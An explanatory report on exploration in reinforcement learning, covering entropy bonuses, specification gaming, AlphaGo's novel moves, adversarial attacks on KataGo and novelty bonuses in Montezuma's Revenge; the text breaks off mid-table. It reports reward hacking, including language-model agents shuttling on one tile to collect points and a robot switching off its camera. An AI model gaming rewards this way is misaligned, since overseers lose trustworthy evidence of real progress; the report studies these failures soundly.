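# Exploration in Reinforcement Learning as a Source of New Strategies and Unsafe Behavior

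## How a learning agent searches, and what it can find

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated robot body or a conversation. A training process scores the result and adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers have used the method to beat professional Go players, control plasma in fusion reactors and teach language models mathematics and programming. Nobody has to show the agent how to do the task, so it can find solutions that no person had in mind. Some of these are discoveries, but others earn a high score without doing the task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of machine-learning systems that surprised their developers, and argues that the same optimization process produces both kinds of solution.

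At each step, the agent receives a state, which describes its current situation, and selects an action. Its policy is the rule for selecting actions, usually a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of turning left and a 30% chance of turning right in a given state. The reward is a number that the training process assigns to behavior and is designed to increase. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, such as one game or one answer. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard setting, in which rewards can arrive after every action. The return is the sum of these rewards, with later ones usually counting somewhat less, and the goal of training is a policy with the highest possible expected return.

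Language models fit the same scheme. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), the policy as the model itself, and a rollout as a full response. The reward typically comes only at the end, for instance 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. A model can learn a new line of reasoning from its own rollouts only if it first happens to write that reasoning in one of them.

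Every learning agent faces a tradeoff between exploration, which means trying actions it does not currently believe to be best, and exploitation, which means repeating the best-known action. "Exploitation" in this textbook sense is unrelated to the exploits discussed below. Suppose an agent has found a way to earn 5 points per rollout. Trying something else will probably earn less, but it is the only way to discover a strategy that earns 8.

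### The update that does the learning

Many current systems learn by a policy gradient, and its oldest form, REINFORCE, fits on one line:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers (the weights of a neural network), α is a small step size, R is the return, and π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction to move θ to make the action just taken more probable. A larger return moves θ further in that direction. In practice, as Mnih and colleagues explain, programmers subtract from R a baseline, which is an estimate of the return expected from that state. The difference is called the advantage. Using it makes an action more probable if it did better than expected and less probable if it did worse.

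The simplest possible policy shows what this amounts to. Take a single state, give each action one adjustable score z, and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule, which gives higher-scoring actions exponentially more weight. Averaged over the actions that the policy might sample, one update changes the score of action a by

α · π(a) · (R(a) − R̄)

where R̄ is the average reward under the current policy. The speed at which an action gains ground is therefore the product of how often the policy already takes it and how far its reward exceeds the average. A rare action gains slowly even if it is excellent. An action that the policy never takes gains nothing.

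The formula contains only a reward and a probability. It has no term for what the designers intended, or for whether an observer would call the behavior clever or cheating. The designers' intentions can affect the agent only through R or through the environment in which the agent earns R.

### Setting the breadth of the search, and measuring it

Without intervention, the update narrows the agent's search. When an action succeeds, the agent takes it more often, so the action receives further updates. Designers can counteract this narrowing in several ways.

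The crudest way for an agent to explore is to take random actions. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. Mnih and colleagues ran many copies of an agent in parallel and gave each its own ε, because the variety made learning more robust.

A second method adds a term to the objective itself. The entropy of a policy in state s measures how evenly it spreads its probability:

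H(π) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

A policy that chooses each of four actions 25% of the time has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. If it chooses one action 97% of the time and the other three 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17, and if it always chooses the same action, the entropy is zero. The entropy bonus adds β∇H to the update, where H is the entropy and the weight β sets how strongly training favors varied action choices, regardless of reward. Mnih and colleagues, who credit the idea to Williams and Peng (1991), found that the bonus discouraged agents from settling too early on a mediocre course of action.

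Language models also have a sampling temperature, τ. The model computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary and then samples with probabilities

π(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

At temperature τ = 1, three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The rounded probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% at τ = 0.5, and 51%, 31% and 19% at τ = 2. Raising the temperature produces more variety but also more nonsense, while lowering it produces more repetition and fewer new solutions. *Let it Calm* (2025) addresses this trade-off by exploring more at the start of each response, where varied choices help most, and less toward the end. Another approach changes the reward instead of the sampling, by adding a novelty bonus when the agent reaches states it has rarely or never seen.

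The entropy weight β is hard to set, because too small a value fails to stop the narrowing and too large a value makes the policy erratic. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that a well-chosen weight slowed the collapse of entropy and improved test results, but the right value depended so heavily on the training data that it was hard to pick in advance. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead adjusted the weight while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, raising it slightly whenever entropy fell below its level before training and lowering it otherwise. Accuracy on a competition mathematics test kept rising and ended above that of a model trained without this rule, whose entropy had collapsed early. They also showed, by derivation and by experiment, that tokens with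 positive advantage are the main drivers of the collapse, which is the feedback loop described above. Entropy can collapse as early as step 30, as it did for a search agent described in Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few graphics processors.

Entropy also serves as a measure of exploration breadth, meaning how much of the space of possible behavior the agent tries. Its advantage is that the training software can compute it at every step. In games and robotics, researchers can instead count visits to states or compute the entropy of the distribution of states the agent passes through. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) examines the second measure, among others. For mathematics or code, the number of distinct solutions is closer to what people care about.

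These measures can give conflicting results. Jin and colleagues found that models with higher entropy give more varied responses, but that entropy did not reliably predict performance. Over training, its correlation with the average score was 0.42 on one competition mathematics test, 0.05 on the following year's edition and −0.89 on a programming test. Yang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that temperature and entropy act on one token at a time, so a model can produce a hundred differently worded solutions that all follow the same plan. A designer who turns up either setting will get more varied wording, but may not get more varied strategies.

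### CoastRunners and the specification exploit

The best-known case of an agent finding the wrong thing comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people who play it understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained using the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than the agent could have earned by completing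 the course normally.

The learning algorithm worked correctly. Circling in the lagoon earned a higher return than finishing the race, so the update made circling more probable. A wider search would not have helped, because no ordinary finish scored higher. If anything, more exploration would have brought the agent to the lagoon sooner.

In this report, a specification exploit is a behavior that satisfies the objective as written but misses the outcome the designers intended. This standard description comes from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) in *Specification gaming*, and "reward hacking" is a common synonym. By 2020 they had gathered around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the red block over, without stacking it.

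The fault in such cases can lie in the reward or in the environment. In CoastRunners, points for targets were a poor stand-in for racing, but Dharna and colleagues point out that the course mattered as much. With no lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places, the same reward would probably have produced a racing boat. They distinguish flawed rewards, which call for a change in what the agent earns points for, from environments with too few constraints, which call for fixing a bug or enforcing a rule that everyone had taken for granted. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, and CoastRunners is a borderline case.

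A harder problem is that an exploit and a novel strategy can look alike during training. A novel strategy here means high-reward behavior that people had not foreseen and that the designers accept once they understand it. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled experts in its match against Lee Sedol, and write that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Both are unexpected ways of getting a high reward, and they differ in whether the specification matched what the designers wanted, which the reward does not measure. Theorists have since defined formally when a reward is open to hacking. Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss, so designers have to specify the task more exactly as algorithms improve.

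*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reproduces the boat race on a small grid, with language models as the agents. In this environment, called Boat Race, arrow tiles around a track give points to an agent that enters them in the right direction. A hidden reward, which the agent never received, measured actual progress around the track. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and none showed a gap between the two rewards before training. During training, they quickly began stepping on and off a single arrow tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the training reward settled at about +22 while the hidden reward ended near 0, compared with roughly +50 for an agent that completes laps.

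They attribute the exploit to a failure of exploration. The models were competent enough to find the nearest source of points at once, the update reinforced it, and they never sampled a full lap. An entropy bonus, the usual remedy, left the exploit in place at a weight of 0.01 and made the output incoherent at 0.1. More exploration alone may not have been enough, however. A much larger model that completed laps without any training on the task collected about 48 points of hidden reward but only about 24 of observed reward. By those figures, running laps earns about two points more observed reward than shuttling on and off a tile, so even if a model had stumbled on laps, training would have favored them only slightly.

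### Harm while searching, and exploits that last

Discussions of risk in reinforcement learning often confuse two dangers that have different causes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) distinguishes them using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. That would be unsafe exploration, in which the trial action itself does the damage, whatever policy the robot ends up with. If the designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it can also collect the full reward by shutting off its own camera. This is a specification exploit, which may cause no damage during training but remains after training ends.

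The two problems need different remedies. A perfect reward would remove the exploit, but it would not protect the outlet, because an agent that learns only from its own trials finds out that an action is catastrophic by taking it. A simulator makes such trials safe. A simulated robot helicopter can crash ten thousand times without damaging anything, and the burning boat in CoastRunners hurt nobody. But a simulator does not correct the reward, so the agent would still learn to circle.

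The first danger depends partly on the exploration method. Amodei and colleagues note that ε-greedy picks its random actions without trying to avoid dangerous ones. They suspect that more sophisticated methods, which pursue one unfamiliar plan over many steps, could do greater harm, because an agent following a coherent bad plan gets further than one acting at random. Engineers often deal with this by programming the agent to avoid known catastrophes. A helicopter, for example, can have a fixed routine that takes over and gains altitude whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works as long as the possible disasters are few and the designers can list them all, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

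The second danger is that once the agent finds an easy source of high reward, further updates reinforce the behavior that earns it. Amodei and colleagues observe that such an agent "won't be inclined to stop." Over a long training run, the designers may see only that the reward is rising. Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Bad behavior can also survive training when the reward is sound. In Island Navigation, another grid that Çağatan and Zhao used, the observed reward is also the measure of safety, and entering the water ends the attempt. The smaller models learned to walk into the water. Each step subtracted a point, so entering the water early lost fewer points than walking for a long time without reaching the goal, and these models never learned to reach the goal, which carried a large reward. A better search would have helped, and in one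 run the 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal.

### Which comes first

How soon an agent meets an exploit or a novel strategy depends on how rare each is under its current policy. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an exploit turns up in 1 rollout in 1,000 and a novel strategy in 1 in 10,000, with a fixed policy and independent rollouts. The chance that an event with probability p per rollout occurs at least once in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

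| Rollouts so far | Exploit met (1 in 1,000) | Novel strategy met (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10% | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 63% | about 10% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | about 63% |

If no single rollout contains both the exploit and the novel strategy, the agent has a 10 in 11 chance of finding the exploit first, and on average it finds the exploit ten times before it first finds the novel strategy. After 1,000 rollouts, there is a 57% chance that it has found only the exploit and a 3 or 4% chance that it has found only the novel strategy. A team that wants to be 95% sure of seeing the novel strategy needs about 30,000 rollouts, in which the agent would find the exploit about 30 times on average.

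Broader search does not change which behavior the agent is likely to find first. If a higher temperature made both behaviors ten times as common, everything in the table would happen ten times sooner, but the odds would still favor the exploit by ten to one. To change those odds, a designer needs a method that raises one rate more than the other, and neither temperature nor an entropy bonus distinguishes between the two behaviors.

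In real training the policy changes, which increases the exploit's head start. If updates have raised the exploit to 90% of all rollouts and shrunk everything else in proportion, the novel strategy now appears about once in 100,000 rollouts, and the chance of seeing it in the next 10,000 has dropped from 63% to about 10%. The average reward has also risen nearly to the exploit's reward. If the novel strategy's reward is below that average, its advantage is negative, and the update makes it rarer still whenever it appears. An entropy bonus can keep the novel strategy from becoming so rare, but it also leads to more encounters with the exploit and other behaviors.

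If the two rates are swapped, so that the novel strategy turns up once in 1,000 rollouts and the exploit once in 10,000, then after 1,000 rollouts the agent has probably found the novel strategy but not the exploit. The narrowing that was harmful before now offers some protection, because a policy that settles early settles on something the designers want. Stopping training early also becomes a sensible precaution. But if training continues and the search stays broad, the exploit will probably appear eventually, and if it earns more reward than the novel strategy, it can replace the good behavior. The rarer exploit is also harder to catch beforehand. A check of 100 rollouts would miss it 99% of the time. Even 1,000 rollouts with no exploit would rule out, at 95% confidence, only exploits more common than about 3 in 1,000, and this one is 30 times rarer than that.

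## AlphaGo and its successors: new moves where winning is the whole aim

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every line of play. DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. It won 5–0 against the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and 4–1 against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. AlphaGo received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whereas the boat race in CoastRunners gives points along the way.

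### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. Its policy network gives each legal move a probability. The team first trained this network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy with a policy gradient by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. A separate value network learned from the results of self-play games to estimate which player will win from a given position.

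Before each move, AlphaGo runs many simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. At every position s along the way, the simulation takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times simulations have tried it. The sum is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and the constant c sets how strongly the search favors exploration. A move that simulations have seldom tried gets a large bonus, which shrinks each time they try it. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo combines the value network's estimate with the result of a quick play-out to the end of the game, and uses the combined value to update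 Q for every move on the path. After the last simulation, it plays the move that simulations tried most often.

For P, which guides the search, the network trained only on human games worked better than the copy that had become a stronger player through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one, which is the narrowing described in the previous section.

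DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games at all, so it needed another source of variety. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how they added random noise to the probabilities at the root of the search, meaning the position on the actual board:

P(s, a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

Here p is the network's own probability and η is a set of random proportions that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03. This value is so low that a few moves receive most of the weight in each draw.

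For example, suppose that c = 1 and that a favorite move has a probability of 50% and an average result of 0.1. A rival with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and no visits starts with Q = 0. If the favorite takes all the other visits, the search first tries the rival after about 11,000 simulations, but AlphaGo Zero ran only 1,600 per move during training. If the rival receives 20% of the noise, its probability rises to about 5% and the search tries it within the first 20 simulations. The search drops the move if it turns out badly, but visits it more often if it turns out well. Training then adjusts the network to match the visit counts, so the network gives a successful move a higher probability next time.

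### Move 37

The best-known product of this kind of search is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who was with the DeepMind team in Seoul, recalls that players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some onlookers thought the person placing its stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, another member of the team, was watching at the London office, where a colleague who knew the game well was explaining the moves. The colleague stopped explaining, and the people there spent the next hour or two trying to work out the plan. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) reports that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it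 to win.

Fan Hui says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose the move in that position. For an agent certain to play the move, a KL penalty for diverging from human play would have been about 9.2 (the natural logarithm of 10,000) times the penalty's weight.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, says in the same exhibition that a creative move must be effective as well as original, since anyone can play an original move by playing at random. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game met both conditions. DeepMind gave it the same odds of 1 in 10,000, and it won Lee the game by leading AlphaGo to misjudge the position. Yet according to Go Magic's *The Story of AlphaGo*, later analysis with much stronger programs suggested that the move should not have worked, so it would probably have failed against the best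 possible reply.

### What the programs and their human students learned

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict human moves. That network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

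During training, AlphaGo Zero found common human joseki, the standard corner sequences that people have refined over centuries, without having seen them. It later played previously unknown variations more often. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was the 3-3 invasion, which is also common among professionals, but it later replaced this with a new version. Human beginners learn ladders, a type of capture, early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

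DeepMind then generalized the method in AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) explains that earlier chess programs were already superhuman, but their designers had tuned them closely to chess. AlphaZero started with only the rules and within hours learned to beat the best of those programs. Hassabis writes that it found interesting new strategies even though people had already analyzed chess heavily with computers.

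Professional Go players soon began to copy the programs' moves. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) describes them trying AlphaGo's 3-3 invasions in tournaments without consistent success, perhaps because they did not yet know how to follow up. But *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, found that move quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. The study measured quality by using KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice.

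Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the novel move in each game, the first to create a sequence not found in any earlier game in their database. Before superhuman programs arrived, novel moves had a winning chance about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09. By these estimates, novel moves were still no better than other moves on average.

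Memorizing the machines' moves cannot explain all of this improvement. It remains when Shin and colleagues exclude the roughly 40% of moves that match KataGo's choice, and it extends to moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position not seen in earlier games. They do not claim to have proved that novelty caused the better play. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that suggests the programs mattered. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. However, Shin and colleagues use KataGo to measure the quality of play, so some of the measured gain may reflect players adopting the style of similar programs.

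### Giving up the safety margin

Programs for other games have also departed from expert habits, often by taking risks that experts avoid. Libratus beat top professionals in 2017 at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players may bet everything they have. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, its co-creator Noam Brown recalls that people usually bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, and perhaps $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. A professional with the second-best possible hand might then spend five minutes deciding whether to call. Experts had long ignored overbets, which are bets larger than the pot, because they associated them with bad players, but many adopted them after the match.

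Diplodocus, which Meta AI introduced in 2022, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players may not talk to each other. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, describes how, as Germany, traditionally a land power, it built fleets to attack Scandinavia. This left the border with France weakly defended, and the opening would have failed if France had attacked, but most French players did not because they saw no threat in a German navy. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, then later recaptured it and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players could raise their average results by adopting the German opening, but he does not play it in full because he dislikes the thought of throwing away a game that might have gone well.

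Dharna and colleagues argue that the pattern arises because training maximizes the agents' expected reward, while people give extra weight to the worst case. Suppose a cautious opening always earns 50 points and a risky one earns 100 points 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. The risky opening averages 60 points, so a reward-maximizing agent will choose it, even though it fails in two games out of five. Training therefore discourages the margin that experts keep for bad outcomes whenever that margin lowers the average score.

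The two programs took different kinds of risk. Brown says that overbetting works only with the right balance of strong and weak hands, so that an opponent cannot tell a bluff from a winning hand. An overbet can lose a lot of money in one hand and still be sound against a strong opponent. The German opening, by contrast, relied on France making a mistake and would lose its value once French players learned to attack.

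### Why the surprises did no harm, and where that argument is weak

This unusual play was harmless, mainly because the reward matched what the designers wanted. The rules of Go define a win completely, so a win by strange moves still counts. AlphaGo could earn its reward only by winning, whereas the CoastRunners agent could collect points without finishing the race. Failure also did no harm, because a bad strategy could only lose one of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games.

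But this argument holds only if people play by the rules used in training, and if an agent that beats copies of itself also plays well against other opponents. Either condition can fail. AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring, a system designed for computers, but played its matches under Chinese rules. At the end of a game, human players agree which stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting. Tromp-Taylor scoring leaves them on the board.

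In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found weaknesses of both kinds in KataGo. They trained adversary agents against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarded them for beating it. The adversaries could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but could not see its weights.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained exploited the scoring rules. It took one corner and scattered stones through the territory that KataGo controlled. KataGo appeared to have won and passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the stray stones meant that KataGo got no points for that territory. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until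 passing could no longer change the result. With this rule, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games, and KataGo played about as well as before.

They repeated the attack against this protected version, and the new adversary learned a quite different strategy. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players. At 10 million simulations, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than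 90% of games.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it won again after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defenses of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One defense alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type caused the weakness. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

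| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Type of attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | ring | 97% |
| Same, with the rule against early passing | 4,096 | ring | 96% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | ring | 47% |
| Same, December 2023 | 4,096 | ring | 65% |
| Same, December 2023 | 512 | gift of two stones | 91% |
| Same, May 2024 | 65,536 | ring | 56% |
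| KataGo after nine rounds, last attacker | 65,536 | ring | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, new attacker | 512 | ring | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | ring | 78% |

Training on known attacks protected KataGo against those attacks but not against new ones. The vision transformer, which had trained only on games against itself, also lost to a ring attack. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that a person would handle easily. The defenses did make attacks harder. The new attacker in the nine-round experiment, for instance, won only 4% of games at 4,096 simulations. But in that experiment, finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

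Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the problem. An agent that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that can exploit its mistake. If neither side attacks rings, misjudging them loses no games, so training does not correct the error. Randomness in self-play did not expose the mistake, but a search with a different opponent did. The starting point of that search also mattered. The one attack in the table that did not use a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, came from an adversary that the researchers had restarted from an early stage of training to encourage exploration.

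The passing trick is best classed as a specification exploit. It was legal, and KataGo had trained under the same scoring rules, so its early pass was a real mistake. But the win depended on a convention adopted to make scoring easier for computers, and human players would have removed the stray stones before counting. The ring attack has a better claim to be a discovery. It captures stones in the ordinary way, nobody is known to have used it against KataGo in the three years after the program's release, and people can learn it. But it uncovered a fact about Go programs rather than a better way to play Go, which makes it closer to Lee's Move 78 than to Move 37. This difference cannot be seen in the reward, because every win counts as +1. It shows up when the opponent changes, since the ring adversary beats a superhuman program but loses to an amateur.

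## Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack: rewarding an agent for novelty

Every game of Go produces a winner, so AlphaGo Zero received useful rewards even while playing at random. In many other tasks, an agent that acts at random almost never earns a reward. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what a player must do to earn the first points: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a raised platform, climb down a second ladder, jump to avoid an enemy, and climb a third ladder to a golden key. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent that explored by taking random actions, still scored 0 after 200 million frames of play.

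A policy-gradient agent can get stuck in the same way, because if every rollout earns zero, no action does better than average. Random play quickly becomes less likely to succeed as the required sequence of actions gets longer. If each step offers four options and only one is right, random play gets five steps right about once in 1,000 attempts, but twenty steps right about once in a trillion.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent in Montezuma's Revenge picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. By 2018, agents with no special exploration method could reach about 2,500 points, but little more. Pitfall, another Atari game, is harder still. It has only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points, so ordinary agents learned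 to stand still or pace near the start.

### Counting visits

A novelty bonus gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. The training process replaces the game's reward e with e + i, where i is larger in states the agent has seldom visited. The simplest version counts visits and sets i = β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and β is a weight. It uses a square root because uncertainty about an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. When there are few enough states to count, theorists can prove a limit on how much reward such an agent loses while learning.

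Raw counts are useless on a video game screen, because an enemy that has moved by one pixel makes a new state and almost every count stays at zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, estimated counts from a density model, a program that learns how probable each screen is. Let ρ be the model's probability for a screen, and ρ′ its probability for the same screen after seeing it once more. If the model were really counting, ρ would equal N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1), where n̂ is the total number of observations. Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

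N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose ρ is 1%. If one more sighting raises the probability to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is 1, but if the probability rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is 99. The model learns little from a screen that resembles many earlier ones, even if that exact screen is new.

The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 after one visit and about 0.005 after a hundred. Within 50 million frames, an agent with this bonus was consistently moving through 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, and one run reached 6,600 points. Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero points.

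### Predicting a random network

Burda and colleagues replaced the density model with two neural networks. The target network, f, has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing, but the same screen always produces the same ones. The predictor network, f̂, has adjustable weights θ and trains on the screens that the agent visits, learning to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

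i(x) = ‖f̂(x; θ) − f(x)‖²

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs like those they trained on, so an unfamiliar room gives a large bonus. The bonus shrinks as the agent returns to the room and the predictor improves. Because the size of the errors varies between games and over time, the training process divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much the total bonus varies.

In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target perfectly on every screen, which would remove the bonus even from places the agent had never been. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits, training a predictor mostly on zeros plus a varying number of examples of a second digit. Its error on new pictures of the second digit fell as the number of those examples grew, so the error did measure familiarity.

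The researchers also had to decide whether the agent should count rewards it could earn after "game over." They let it count future novelty bonuses, because an exploring agent that dies loses only the time needed to replay the beginning. They stopped counting the game's own points at "game over," because otherwise an agent could collect an early reward, die deliberately and repeat the cycle forever.

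The method, random network distillation, averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same kind of agent without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. With 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel, the average rose to 10,070. The best run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500, but agents rarely finished the first level. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the last room lies behind two doors. To save two keys for those doors, the agent has to give up the immediate reward for opening two easier ones, and the bonus for saving keys was too small for it to learn to do this.

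Part of the progress came from better learning algorithms rather than better bonuses. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses on the same strong agent and found that the older pseudo-counts matched the newer methods, reaching 5,000 points within 200 million frames. The comparison left out techniques that Burda and colleagues had found important to their final score. Researchers are still refining the bonus. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

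### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) proposed two reasons why exploration driven by bonuses stalls. The first, detachment, happens because collecting a bonus uses it up. An agent might explore half of a western maze, wander by chance into an eastern one and exhaust it. The route back to the unexplored half of the western maze no longer earns a bonus, and the agent has probably forgotten it. The second, derailment, happens because the agent has to repeat a long, exact sequence of actions to reach the edge of known territory, while its own random actions keep interrupting it. If exploration disrupts 5% of actions, the agent completes a 100-action sequence only 0.6% of the time.

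Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8-pixel grayscale image, so that similar screens fall into the same cell, and for each cell it stores a saved copy of the game and the actions that led there. It repeatedly picks a cell, favoring those that it has seldom visited or that recently led somewhere new, restores the saved game, and takes random actions for 100 frames, usually repeating the previous action. After each run, it adds any new cells to the archive and replaces a stored route if it has found one with a higher score, or a shorter one with the same score. This phase uses no neural network.

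The stored routes work only if the game plays out the same way each time, so a second phase trains a neural network in a version of the game with random disturbances. Training starts near the end of a successful route. Once the network can match the route's score from there, the starting point moves earlier, and this repeats until the network plays from the beginning.

The table shows average scores on Montezuma's Revenge. In the versions with game knowledge, the cells record the player's position, room, level and keys instead of a shrunken image.

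| Year | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DQN with random actions | 0 |
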